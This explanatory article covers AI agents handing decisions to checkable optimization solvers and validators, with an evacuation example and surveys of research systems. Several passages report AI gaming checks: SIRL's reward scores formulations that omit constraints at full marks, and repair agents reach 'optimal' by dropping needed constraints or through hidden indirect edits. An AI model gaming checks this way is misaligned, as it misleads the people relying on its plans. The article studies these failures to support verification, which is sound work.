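# Having AI agents route decisions through classical solvers that people can check

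## What does it mean for an AI agent to hand a decision to a solver?

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under limits on money, time and equipment, such as how to route trucks, staff a hospital or schedule a factory. In its standard method, a specialist writes the decision down as a mathematical problem, and a computer program called a solver then finds the best answer or shows that there is none. The method dates from the 1940s, when George Dantzig, an American mathematician who had worked on planning for the US Army Air Force during the war, devised the simplex algorithm for solving such problems. More recent uses include food delivery by the United Nations and radiotherapy for cancer patients (Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*).

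The first step has long been the bottleneck because few people know how to do it. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of it. An AI agent, meaning an LLM that can run programs and take many steps toward a goal on its own, can therefore handle a decision in two ways. It can come up with a plan and carry it out, which leaves people with the plan and whatever reasons the AI gives for it, or it can write the decision as a formal problem, pass the problem to a solver and use the answer. Using a solver also leaves a written statement of the goal and the limits, and an answer that people can check without trusting the AI.

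### A small example

Suppose a town has to evacuate a district by bus and van. A bus trip moves 30 people and uses 3 units of fuel. A van trip moves 20 people and uses 1 unit. The town has 90 units of fuel and can run at most 50 trips. Only buses can carry wheelchairs, and enough residents use wheelchairs that at least 25 trips must be by bus. How many trips of each kind should the town run to move as many people as possible?

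The formal statement of a decision, its formulation, has four parts. The variables are the quantities to choose, here the number of bus trips *b* and of van trips *v*. The constraints are the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. The objective is the quantity that the solver should make as large or as small as possible. The data are the numbers that fill all this in. For the evacuation the whole formulation fits in five lines:

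```
maximize    30b + 20v        people moved
subject to   3b +   v ≤ 90   fuel
              b +   v ≤ 50   trip slots
              b       ≥ 25   wheelchairs
              b, v are whole numbers, zero or more
```

The best plan is 25 bus trips and 15 van trips, which moves 1,050 people. It uses all 90 units of fuel and leaves 10 trip slots empty. The problem is small enough to see why. With 25 or more bus trips, fuel runs out before trip slots do. One bus trip moves 30 people and burns as much fuel as three van trips, which move 60. So the town should run only as many buses as the wheelchair users require and spend the rest of the fuel on vans.

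This kind of intuition quickly fails as problems grow. Assigning one of three start times to each of ten schools already allows 59,049 schedules, and industrial problems are far larger.

### Kinds of problem, kinds of solver

A linear program's objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the variables, as in the evacuation, but the variables may take fractional values. Solvers handle even very large linear programs efficiently.

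A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The evacuation problem is a MILP because the number of bus trips must be whole. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 also let a MILP express yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a warehouse. The whole-number requirement makes these problems harder to solve. Every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case, according to *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on mixed-integer programming.

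Constraint programming suits scheduling and timetabling, where the rules are often easier to state directly ("no driver is on two trips at once") than as weighted sums. The solver works out which values each rule excludes, tries one of the remaining values, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

SAT solvers take a logical formula over true-or-false variables and determine whether any assignment makes it true. For instance, the formula "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is true whenever x is true. SAT is a textbook example of a problem that is hard in theory, yet *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes how solvers improved by orders of magnitude from around 2000 and became an everyday tool. SMT solvers extend the idea to formulas that contain arithmetic, lists and other structures. Engineers use both kinds for verification by writing a formula that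 describes a system breaking one of its rules. If nothing can make the formula true, the system as described cannot break that rule.

A classical planner takes a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, and looks for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. This input format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971.

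### What comes back

Most MILP solvers use a method called branch and bound. *Mixed Integer Programming*, a primer from Gurobi, which makes a leading commercial solver, describes the method. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that is left. If the answer is in whole numbers, the solver stops, as it does in the evacuation problem at 25 and 15. Otherwise it picks a variable with a fractional value, say 5.7, and splits the problem into one version where that variable is at most 5 and another where it is at least 6. It repeats this on each half and drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Throughout, the solver tracks two figures that it can report, the value of the best plan found and a bound that no plan can exceed. The difference between them is called the gap, and when it reaches zero, the plan is optimal.

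A solver run can end in several ways. "Optimal" means that no better plan exists for the problem as written, though Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* notes that this holds only up to small numerical tolerances. "Infeasible" means that no plan meets all the constraints. With only 70 units of fuel, the evacuation would be infeasible because 25 bus trips need 75. "Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without limit, which would happen if the formulation left out both the fuel limit and the trip limit. Because a real town has a finite number of people to evacuate, this outcome usually points to a forgotten constraint.

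The solver may also run out of time. Suppose it stops with a plan of 27 bus trips and 9 van trips, which moves 990 people, and an upper bound of 1,050. The plan is then at most 60 people short of the best, a gap of just under 6%. It may even be the best plan, with only the proof missing. Google's *Enum Status*, a reference page for its own optimization service, lists "feasible" and "optimal" as separate results for this reason. An AI can easily lose this distinction when it summarizes the run, but anyone can recover it by checking the status.

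### From request to action

The solver's run is one stage out of about seven, and a different party does the work at almost every one.

The decision starts as a request. A coordinator tells the agent to get as many people out as possible with the fuel on hand, and may not think to mention wheelchairs. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) notes that problem descriptions often contain implicit constraints that human experts have to infer. Asking questions helps a great deal. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had an AI agent plan start times for ten San Francisco schools in nearly 3,500 conversations with simulated stakeholders, each with its own preferences. The agent reached the stakeholder's best plan 65% of the time over a full conversation, against 17% in a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to say everything at once. LLMs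 played the stakeholders, so the percentages may not carry over to real principals, but the difference is large. At this stage, a person can inspect the conversation to see what the agent asked and what nobody brought up.

Next the LLM writes the formulation. *OPT-Engine* (2026) separates three layers: the request in words, the mathematical model, and the code that feeds the model to a particular solver. Errors can enter when the request is turned into a model or the model into code, and a reader can look for them by comparing each layer with the one before it. *OptiAgent* (2026) argues that expert users need to be able to inspect an LLM's modelling choices step by step in order to debug them. Checking is harder for other users. LLMs sometimes misstate problems, and Wasserkrug and colleagues say that decision-makers without training in optimization cannot be expected to validate the mathematical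 model.

The data come from fuel records, vehicle specifications or a register of residents, but sometimes they have no source. Mishra (2026), in *YUKTI*, points out that an LLM has to invent a coefficient to turn a sentence such as "oncologists respond well to clinical content" into a number, and that the resulting plan may be optimal only if the guess is right. Mishra's remedy is to label every quantity as given, assumed or taken from a benchmark, and to record how uncertain it is. With these labels, the coordinator could see that the 90 units came from the depot's records and that the figure of 20 people per van was a guess.

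Solving is the one stage where no LLM needs to be involved. The solver reports a status, a log and, if it stopped early, an optimality gap, and anyone can run the same formulation on a different solver. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a system for pricing travel orders with a similar division, in which the LLM extracts facts from the text and picks among fixed options, and a deterministic program does every calculation. That program calculates prices but does not optimize.

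A person or program then checks the result. Checking that the plan meets the stated constraints takes only arithmetic (3 × 25 + 15 is 90, and 40 trips fit into 50 slots). Confirming that no better plan exists is harder, and some solvers return a certificate, which is data that a simpler program can use to verify the claim. Neither check shows whether the formulation matches what the coordinator meant. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a system for building optimization models interactively, calls solver execution and checks on the objective value "strong but partial validation signals".

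An explanation can draw on the formulation too. Fuel and wheelchairs are binding constraints in the evacuation, meaning that the plan meets them with no room to spare. One more unit of fuel would allow another van trip and move 20 more people, so the shadow price of fuel is 20 people per unit. An eleventh empty trip slot would not move any more people. A person can recompute these facts, whereas an LLM explaining a plan unaided may just produce something plausible. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) reports that LLMs are prone to incorrect and uninformative explanations of optimization results. Its system first derives the reasons from the constraints and then has the LLM put them into prose, which made the explanations more complete and readable on two scheduling problems. A study with human users is still to come.

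In the last step, a dispatcher or the agent itself sends out the vehicles. The check at this step is whether the orders match the plan, since the solver's guarantee covers only the numbers it returned, not how they are used. Wasserkrug and colleagues insist that the decision-maker remains as responsible as before.

### Choosing a plan or checking one

So far the solver has chosen the plan, but the AI can also choose the plan and have the solver only check it. Suppose the agent proposes 28 bus trips and 6 van trips, which would move 960 people. The plan uses 90 units of fuel and 34 slots and has enough buses, so it would pass a check against the constraints alone. A check that also computes the best possible value would show that another plan could move 90 more people.

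Checking a finished plan is usually much easier than finding the best one, and often takes only a short program. Checking also leaves the AI free to use methods that no standard solver offers. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly recommends using optimization to repair or certify the plans that learned systems propose, since those plans may break constraints.

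*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, using the clients' original materials, and ran every submitted plan through a hidden checking program. The agents were free to use solvers or not. In the main comparison, the best of eleven models, Grok 4.6, delivered plans that met all the requirements 88% of the time, and the weakest did so 45% of the time. Feasible plans were about as good as those of the human experts, so most of the best model's shortfall against the experts came from broken constraints, which a checker can detect. But the benchmark had a checker because specialists had already worked out what each client required. An agent facing a new request has no such checker, and if it writes the constraints itself, any constraint it overlooks will be missing from both the plan and the check.

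### The proposal at its strongest

The case for routing decisions through solvers starts from the different strengths of LLMs and solvers. LLMs are good at interpreting a messy situation and identifying its parts, but they are less steady when they make the decisions themselves. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested them on cybersecurity decisions with a known best strategy and found that they often came close to it, but that small changes in framing could shift their choices significantly. A solver has no knowledge of what the problem is about, but it optimizes what it receives and provides a guarantee on the result. Laura Sanità, writing for Bocconi University, concludes that agents combining the two will act "optimally or near-optimally, with explainable and verifiable decision processes".

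Using a solver also makes oversight easier, because people can read a formulation but can't read an LLM's reasons off its billions of parameters. The formulation states the goal in one line and the limits in the others, so people who disagree about the evacuation can argue about whether 25 is the right number of bus trips. Wasserkrug and colleagues favour having the LLM write a model instead of a plan partly because, in high-stakes cases, a specialist can review the assumptions before anyone acts on them. If the solver's answer comes with a proof, people no longer need to trust the AI for the computation, and everything that still requires judgement is in one document.

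All of this depends on the written formulation matching what people meant, and on someone being able to tell when it doesn't. *PEARL* warns that convincing but incorrect solver code could give people, especially non-experts, a false sense of reliability. Does a written formulation let people catch an AI's mistakes, or does it mostly make those mistakes look rigorous?

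## How do systems that turn a request into a solver problem work?

The way an AI writes a formulation affects which mistakes show up along the way. In most current systems, an LLM writes the problem piece by piece, a program runs the solver, and error messages go back to the LLM for another try.

### From word problems to a pipeline

The NL4Opt competition of 2022 posed the task in a simple form. Its dataset held 1,101 descriptions of linear programs, which averaged about 500 characters and had no tables of data (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *OptiMUS-0.3*). *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reprints one about a company that must deliver at least 200 tires to remote sites. A plane carries 10 tires per trip for $1,000, and a truck carries 6 for $700. The company has $22,000, cannot make more plane trips than truck trips, and wants as few trips as possible. With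 *x* plane trips and *y* truck trips, the constraints are 10*x* + 6*y* ≥ 200, 1,000*x* + 700*y* ≤ 22,000 and *x* ≤ *y*, and the objective is to minimize *x* + *y*. The minimum is 26 trips, for instance 12 by plane and 14 by truck.

Entrants had to label the parts of each problem in the text and then generate the mathematical formulation. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *OptimAI* that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose LLM, outperformed the competition's winner at both tasks, though ChatGPT still got coefficients wrong, added redundant constraints and left out variables.

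Real requests are longer. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention an energy problem whose documentation runs to 60 pages, and LLMs make more mistakes as descriptions grow. Their system, OptiMUS, therefore has the LLM write a model in small pieces. For the evacuation problem, it would work roughly like this:

1. The LLM lists the numbers in the request and names each one, for instance `FuelLimit` for the 90 units of fuel. The system stores the numbers separately, so later prompts contain only the names.
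2. The LLM writes the objective and each constraint as a plain sentence, such as "Total fuel used cannot exceed FuelLimit."
3. It turns each sentence into mathematics and defines the variables it needs, which gives 3*b* + *v* ≤ `FuelLimit`.
4. It writes a short piece of code for each formula. The system keeps a record of which variables appear in which constraint, so each prompt contains only what that piece requires.
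5. An ordinary program joins the pieces and runs them, and the Gurobi solver returns a plan and its objective value.
6. If the code crashes, the LLM receives the error message and may change any part of the code. It gets up to five attempts.

The debugging in the last step deals with code that fails to run. To find mistakes in the optimization model, OptiMUS prompts the LLM with questions based on common errors, such as whether both sides of a constraint have the same units. In one example, this exposed a constraint that had euros times items of clothing on one side and items of clothing on the other.

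The LLM can also rate its confidence in each piece from 1 to 5, and OptiMUS can refer anything below 5 to the user or to a stronger LLM. In one case, Llama-3-70B had to decide whether a limit on the share of prices that could change was a constraint. It gave a confidence of 2 because the limit might be only a guideline. GPT-4o then classified it as a firm rule and kept it. Both models were inferring what the client meant, which the client could have clarified directly. The researchers turned this feature off by default in their experiments so that the tests could run without a user.

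OptiMUS also has a web version that lets users inspect and correct the output of every LLM step. Its designers assume that the description contains all the information the model needs. If the coordinator never mentions wheelchairs, the evacuation code will still run without crashing and its units will match, so neither check would reveal the omission.

### Dividing the work among agents

OptimAI uses a separate agent for each stage of the pipeline. A formulator writes the mathematics. A planner proposes several ways to solve the problem, including which of eight optimization tools to use. A coder writes a program for each plan, and a code critic studies the error messages and suggests fixes. Different LLMs can fill these roles. With GPT-4o in every role, the system solved 79.1% of the problems in NLP4LP, a dataset from the OptiMUS project. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, as the planner,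 it solved 88.1%.

The system also decides when to give up on a plan. Another agent scores each plan by how promising it looks, and the system next debugs the plan with the highest value of

```
score + c × √( ln(total attempts on all plans) / attempts on this plan )
```

where *c* sets how readily the system tries alternatives. The count for each plan starts at 1. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and two plans score 0.8 and 0.6. OptimAI would debug the higher-scoring plan twice. By then its value would have fallen to 1.14 and the other plan's would have risen to 1.19, so the system would switch. Switching matters because the plan that eventually works is the first choice only about 40% of the time.

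This search ends when a program works. Over 99% of OptimAI's programs ran without error, but its best version correctly answered only 82.3% of the 605 problems in Optibench. Most of its errors were therefore silent failures, in which the program ran normally but solved the wrong problem. Thind and colleagues also report that removing the planner cut "productivity" by a factor of 5.8. They measure productivity in lines of code per thousand tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), so this figure is weak evidence of how much the planner helps the system formulate problems correctly.

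Large data files cause a different problem. A one-paragraph business request may refer to a spreadsheet with thousands of rows, and the LLM has to find the rows that matter. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation* on 101 problems, half of which needed at least 100 variables. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then OpenAI's and Google's flagship models, fell below 50% once the input exceeded 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words.

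LEAN-LLM-OPT has a library of 96 solved problems. One agent classifies the request, for instance as resource allocation or transportation. A second agent uses similar problems from the library to write step-by-step instructions for this kind of model, including which data to look for. The last agent follows the instructions, retrieves the data with special tools and writes the formulation. The system was more than 76% accurate both with GPT-4.1 and with a small open model. It also did well on planning problems from Singapore Airlines, although there were only 36 of them and they used simulated data.

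In one sample from the library, a shop wants to maximize revenue from one brand of Nike shoes, using data in a sales file. The model uses the four rows for that brand and caps sales of each shoe at the lower of its inventory and its demand. The request also includes a rule that trading starts only if total demand is at least 100, but the reference model, which experts wrote, omits it. The omission doesn't affect this result because total demand is 146, but anyone who reused the model in a month when demand fell below 100 could get a plan that breaks the shop's rule.

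The same approach works for planning tasks outside the usual operations research benchmarks. LLMFP, a system from MIT, has an LLM write a planning problem as an optimization problem and passes it to a solver. Across nine planning problems, it succeeded 83 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the LLM.

### Training on the solver's answer

The systems described so far use existing LLMs without changing them. Chen and colleagues instead trained a small LLM, with 7 billion parameters, to write formulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Their method, SIRL, calculates the reward automatically by running the model's code. In the first stage of training, an attempt earns

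- 0.5 points if the reasoning, the mathematical model and the code appear in the right order with the right labels,
- 1 point if the code runs, and
- 2 points if the objective value is within 0.01 of a reference value.

A later stage adds a bonus for correct answers that use more advanced techniques, such as yes-or-no variables. Without this stage, accuracy on one of the harder benchmarks fell from 62.1% to 55.0%.

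The 2 points for accuracy depend only on the objective value. The constraints and the plan itself don't count. The evacuation problem, whose correct value is 1,050 people, would score as follows in the first stage:

| What the LLM writes | Objective value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulation | 1,050 | 3.5 |
| Trip limit missing | 1,050 | 3.5 |
| Whole-number requirement missing | 1,050 | 3.5 |
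| Wheelchair constraint missing | 1,200 | 1.5 |
| Code that crashes | none | 0.5 |

A formulation that leaves out the wheelchair constraint loses points because the solver then finds a plan that moves more people with fewer buses. Leaving out the trip limit doesn't lower the score, since the best plan leaves ten slots empty anyway. If the town had 120 units of fuel, that omission would matter, because the solver would plan 70 trips when the town can run only 50. In general, a formulation that omits a constraint still gets full marks under this reward whenever the constraint doesn't change the best value for the numbers in the training problem.

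The reference values can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues used an LLM to generate new problems from 686 cases, then had an LLM solve each problem in ten similar roles, such as "a skilled Python engineer" and "a seasoned operations research scientist". For each problem, they kept the answer that agreed best with the others on the objective value, on whether to maximize or minimize, and on the number of whole-number and yes-or-no variables. This voting removes occasional errors, but if most of the roles misread a problem in the same way, their wrong answer becomes the reference value and training rewards the model for repeating it.

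SIRL made the small model much better. It averaged 62.1% across five benchmarks, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry, 96% of its programs ran and returned a valid result, but only 33% gave the right value.

Training also has to keep the model from drifting into malformed output. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Chen and colleagues applied this penalty to the formulation and the code but not to the reasoning. When they removed the penalty, the share of programs that ran properly on a difficult benchmark fell from 88% to 73%, partly because the model started to add irrelevant constraints based on the background story.

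Training can also use a second model to judge the reasoning, rather than relying only on the objective value. In one design, a critic model writes an assessment of each finished attempt as a whole. Training uses this assessment and the solver's result to choose which attempts to prefer, and the two models improve together over several rounds. This could penalize a missing trip limit that the objective value doesn't reveal, but the critic is also an LLM and may misread the request in the same way as the model it judges.

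### Repairing an infeasible model

When a solver finds a problem infeasible, it can often show which constraints conflict. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a widely used solver package, describes a tool that finds an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints and variable limits that no plan can satisfy together. Removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable.

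Suppose someone enters 70 units of fuel for the evacuation instead of 90, which is too little for the 25 required bus trips. The IIS then consists of the fuel limit, the minimum of 25 bus trips and the rule that the number of van trips can't be negative. The trip limit is not part of it.

*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) explains a simple way to find such a set, called the deletion filter. The solver drops one constraint at a time and puts it back only if the problem becomes feasible without it, which means the constraint is part of the conflict. The constraints left after one pass form an IIS. A problem may have several IISs, though, and the solver doesn't necessarily return the smallest.

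An IIS shows where the conflict is, but not which constraint to change. In the evacuation, the right repair is to correct the fuel figure. An agent could also lower the minimum to 23 bus trips, and the solver would then report an optimal plan that moves 710 people. If the agent dropped the minimum altogether, the best plan would move 1,100 people, more than the original plan moved with more fuel, but include only 10 bus trips for the wheelchair users. All three repairs would equally satisfy an agent that is only trying to get the solver to report "optimal".

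In *ORLoopBench*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested how well LLMs make such repairs. They broke working linear programs in nine ways, for example by reversing an inequality or adding a contradictory constraint. Each broken program had exactly one correct repair. In some cases the IIS showed only a consequence of the fault, which lay elsewhere, and in others fixing one conflict exposed another. The full collection contains 5,362 problems, including some with whole-number variables.

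The agent receives the description, the broken code and the current IIS. At each step, it can ask the solver for more information, or it can relax, drop or rewrite a constraint. The solver then runs again and, if the problem is still infeasible, computes a new IIS. The main score is the share of problems that reach "optimal" within five repair steps. The researchers also measured how many of the truly conflicting constraints the agent identified, and whether the repaired model had the original objective value.

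Ao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for this task, and it repaired 95.3% of the linear programs within five steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best commercial model in their comparison, repaired 92.4%. On problems with whole-number variables, a version trained on such problems reached 87.1%, compared with 71.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents were much worse at finding the cause. The trained model identified 62.4% of the conflicting constraints on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.7% of the linear programs to "optimal" within five steps but identified only 19.2% of the conflicting constraints, so many of its repairs probably worked by luck. Ao and colleagues had to penalize edits outside the IIS during training, because otherwise models often reached "optimal" through indirect changes that hid the real fault. They also found that when an LLM rewrites the whole program instead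 of editing a constraint, the new program can be feasible but represent the wrong problem.

*OptiRepair* (2026), a system for supply chains, therefore adds a second phase. After the solver reports an "optimal" solution, the agent must check whether it would support sound operational decisions.

Sometimes the formulation is correct but the request is impossible to meet. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that responds to every infeasible result by asking the LLM to revise the model. In that case, the tool uses up all its attempts and reports a failure that it could have diagnosed at once. Worse, a revision might make the model solvable by dropping something the user needs without telling them. *ORPilot* recommends telling the user which requirements conflict, for example that weekly capacity is too low for the minimum demand in week 3, and that one of them must change. Liang and colleagues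 describe an earlier chatbot, OptiChat, that finds the IIS and suggests changes. Explaining the conflict lets the coordinator choose between fuel and wheelchair places.

### Two schedulers from Microsoft

*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, Microsoft developer blog, November 2026) describes a scheduler for sports teams that share a training facility. In its example, Team Red needs two daytime sessions of Muay Thai sparring, each two hours long and at least two days apart. The scheduler has to fit them around other teams' existing sessions and avoid conflicts over teams, rooms and recovery time.

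The user uploads a spreadsheet of the previous training cycle. The application converts the spreadsheet and the user's requirements into explicit constraints in a fixed format, and a person can review them and add guidance. The scheduler then works only with these constraints.

An LLM then chooses candidate dates, uses tools to look up free slots, and proposes a time for each session. Ordinary code keeps the calendar and checks session length, total hours, spacing and conflicts. These checks are deterministic, so the same schedule always gets the same result. The LLM decides what to try next and interprets wishes that are hard to express as strict rules, such as keeping Friday fairly light or holding related activities in the same half of the week. If a run pauses, the user can resume it with new instructions.

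In this design, the LLM chooses the schedule and the code only checks it, so the schedule isn't guaranteed to be the best possible one. A solver could choose the schedule instead if someone turned "fairly light" into a number, such as a penalty for every hour scheduled on a Friday. The schedule would then be optimal for that penalty, but someone would have to decide how large to make it. Sze and Zhang leave that judgement to the LLM, which makes the system flexible but gives users no stated objective to examine. Users can still follow much of what the system did, because it stores the extracted requirements next to the raw spreadsheet rows and a trace of the run.

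Microsoft's OptiMind is a small language model that translates business problems into formulations for a solver. Microsoft tested it with the company Sight Machine at a bottling plant in the American Midwest, where the solver chose the schedule. The team started with one core formulation of how the plant runs and adapted it to questions such as what happens if a machine breaks down or demand shifts. Answers usually took 30 to 90 seconds. Because every variation came from the same core, a reviewer could in principle check the core once and then look only at the changes.

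In Microsoft's own comparison at a single plant, the optimized schedule cut non-productive time, such as cleaning and changing over machines, from 29.7 to 5.9 hours a week. Kurt DeMaagd, a co-founder of Sight Machine, also tried general-purpose models and said that about half the time he didn't know what rules of thumb they were applying. The team found formulating the problem easier than the surrounding work, such as connecting the plant's systems and getting the data to match.

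### Solvers as ordinary tools

General-purpose agents can now do much of this without a fixed pipeline. *CP-Agent* (2025) gives a coding agent short instructions on constraint programming and a Python session that stays open while it works. The agent writes a model, runs it, reads the solver's feedback and revises the model as often as needed. The underlying coding agent is also available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting LLMs to outside software. An assistant that supports the standard can use a solver the same way it uses a search engine or a calendar.

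This makes solvers much easier to use, but the assistant may also decide whether to use one. A town coordinator who asks for an evacuation plan might get a solver's output one day and the LLM's own suggestion the next. The coordinator may not be able to tell which it is unless the assistant keeps the formulation and the solver's status report.

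## How is a solver used to check what an AI proposes?

Even if a coordinator can't tell whether a plan came from a solver or from the LLM, they can have a program check it against written rules before anyone acts on it. The AI's proposals go ahead only if they pass this check.

### Validators and filters

Checks can run before a plan is used or while it is being carried out. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, use the word validator for a program that accepts or rejects a finished plan before it is used. A filter works during execution and changes unacceptable actions into acceptable ones. A runtime monitor also works during execution, but it hands control to a backup system when a violation is close.

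Suppose the agent in the evacuation example proposes 20 bus trips and 30 van trips. The plan would move 1,200 people and stay within the limits on fuel and trips, but a validator would reject it because the wheelchair users need 25 bus trips. A filter would check each trip at the depot. The 25 bus trips need 75 of the 90 units of fuel, which leaves 15 for vans, so if the agent ordered a sixteenth van trip, the filter would send a bus instead.

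Both kinds of check guarantee that any action that passes obeys the encoded rules. This holds however unreliable the AI is, because every proposal has to go through the check. But the rules must be right, since a validator without the wheelchair rule would accept the plan for 1,200 people. The model of the world must be right too. As Samani and Atkeson point out, a filter blocks only the violations that its model can predict. If a bus burns 4 units of fuel per trip but the model assumes 3, the filter would still allow 15 van trips, leaving 75 units, which is enough for only 18 bus trips.

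An LLM can also do the checking, but it can't guarantee that its verdict is correct. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional validator reported the errors and GPT-4 could revise its plans, the number rose to 88. In another version, GPT-4 judged the plans itself and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models probably judge plans better, but they can still make mistakes.

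### Railway signalling data

Trains that use the European Train Control System (ETCS) rely on data about the track, such as speed limits and the positions of equipment. Errors in these data can be dangerous. After a French high-speed train took a 100 km/h turnout at 165 km/h in 2019, investigators recommended using formal proof tools, among others, when evaluating how ETCS data are validated. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how their company, CLEARSY, is adding an LLM to this kind of validation.

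CLEARSY writes its rules in the mathematical language of B, which combines set theory, logic and arithmetic. One rule concerns balises, the transponders on the track that send data to passing trains. Any two in the same group and on the same stretch of track must be at least 5 metres apart. The solver takes about seven seconds to check every such pair and return either "OK" or a counterexample.

CLEARSY plans, but has not yet built, a workflow in which a signalling engineer asks for a change in ordinary language. The LLM would consult the track database and propose an edit, the solver would check the rules that the edit affects, and the engineer would confirm the result. So far, CLEARSY has used Claude to draft the rules and the programs that convert the data, while engineers review the drafts. Some drafts looked plausible but were wrong, for instance because they confused positions along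 one stretch of track with positions in the whole network. Engineers can't rely on the solver to find such mistakes, because a rule that is too weak lets bad data through.

CLEARSY tested 42 rules on a track with deliberate errors. Seven rules failed, each because of one of those errors, and 28 passed. The other seven returned "NONE", meaning the data contained nothing for the rule to check. This result is useful because a rule about the length of loops can't be tested on a track that has no loops.

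The checks still cover only a small share of the rules in the relevant standards. Lecomte and Germain count 147 such rules, 43 of which can be checked with the track data. CLEARSY has written 22 of these, along with 60 rules of its own that mostly concern consistency. An edit that breaks one of the other 125 standard rules could therefore pass. Lecomte and Germain describe only one rejection of the LLM's work in detail, and it had little to do with safety rules. The company's train simulator did not load a scenario file because Claude had written it without the required checksums.

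The approach suits railways because the standards change slowly while the data grow with every new line. Engineers can review a rule once and use it for years.

### Driving decisions

A car can't wait for an engineer to confirm each decision. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, present a system, SanDRA, in which an LLM suggests driving actions and a program verifies them:

1. A program describes the traffic in words. The LLM then ranks three combinations of a speed action (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate or stop) and a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
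2. The program translates each combination into a logical formula. "Accelerate", for example, means that acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout the period.
3. For each time step, reachability analysis calculates all the positions and speeds that the car could have if it carried out the action and avoided the space that other vehicles may occupy.
4. If this set is empty at any step, the car can't carry out the action safely, and the program tries the next combination. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

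An action φ passes if *R*ₖ(φ) ≠ ∅ for every time step *k* from 0 to *h*, where *R*ₖ(φ) is the calculated set and *h* is how far ahead the system checks.

In one example, a car approaches a junction in a German city and the passenger has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This fails the check because, after 2.4 seconds, a vehicle ahead occupies all the space the car could still reach. Moving right at the same speed also fails, but slowing down in the current lane passes. When Lin and colleagues add German traffic rules to the check, slowing down fails too, because the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan then stops the car.

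SanDRA can also pass the sets to the program that plans the car's exact path, so that it searches only inside them. The sets are slightly too large, because calculating them exactly is generally infeasible. An empty set therefore rules an action out, but a non-empty one doesn't strictly prove that a safe path exists. The lasting safety guarantee comes from the fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel.

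Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier LLM driver without formal verification, in three simulated highway settings with 30 runs each. DiLu avoided collisions in 93%, 53% and 77% of the runs. SanDRA avoided them in every run when it allowed for every way other vehicles might move. When it considered only their most likely movements and left out the traffic rules, it avoided collisions in 83%, 73% and 83% of the runs. This version did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic, but the difference was only three runs and may be due to chance. A verified action can still end in a crash if the prediction of how other vehicles will move is wrong.

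Stricter checks also made the car slower. With the traffic rules included, SanDRA spent about a quarter of the time steps in fail-safe braking, and in the lightest traffic the average distance driven fell from 114 to 86 metres. This was partly because the simulation often started the car too close to the one in front.

GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, which was longer than it took to check all 12 combinations of actions. SanDRA can therefore find the safe actions without the LLM and use the LLM to choose among them, for instance based on the passenger's wishes.

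### Rules written for each request

Some rules, such as railway standards and traffic laws, exist before anyone asks the AI for anything, but many everyday requests come with their own. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM write down a request's rules so that a solver can check what an agent did against them.

In an example from FormalJudge, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge first splits the request into a budget rule and a date rule. It then collects the facts the rules refer to, taking them directly from structured records where possible and otherwise asking an LLM. It writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification,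 and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The example also contains an error that Z3 can't detect. The user wanted the stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only requires it to start no earlier than that. A hotel booking from 20 March would pass the check but leave the user without a room for four nights.

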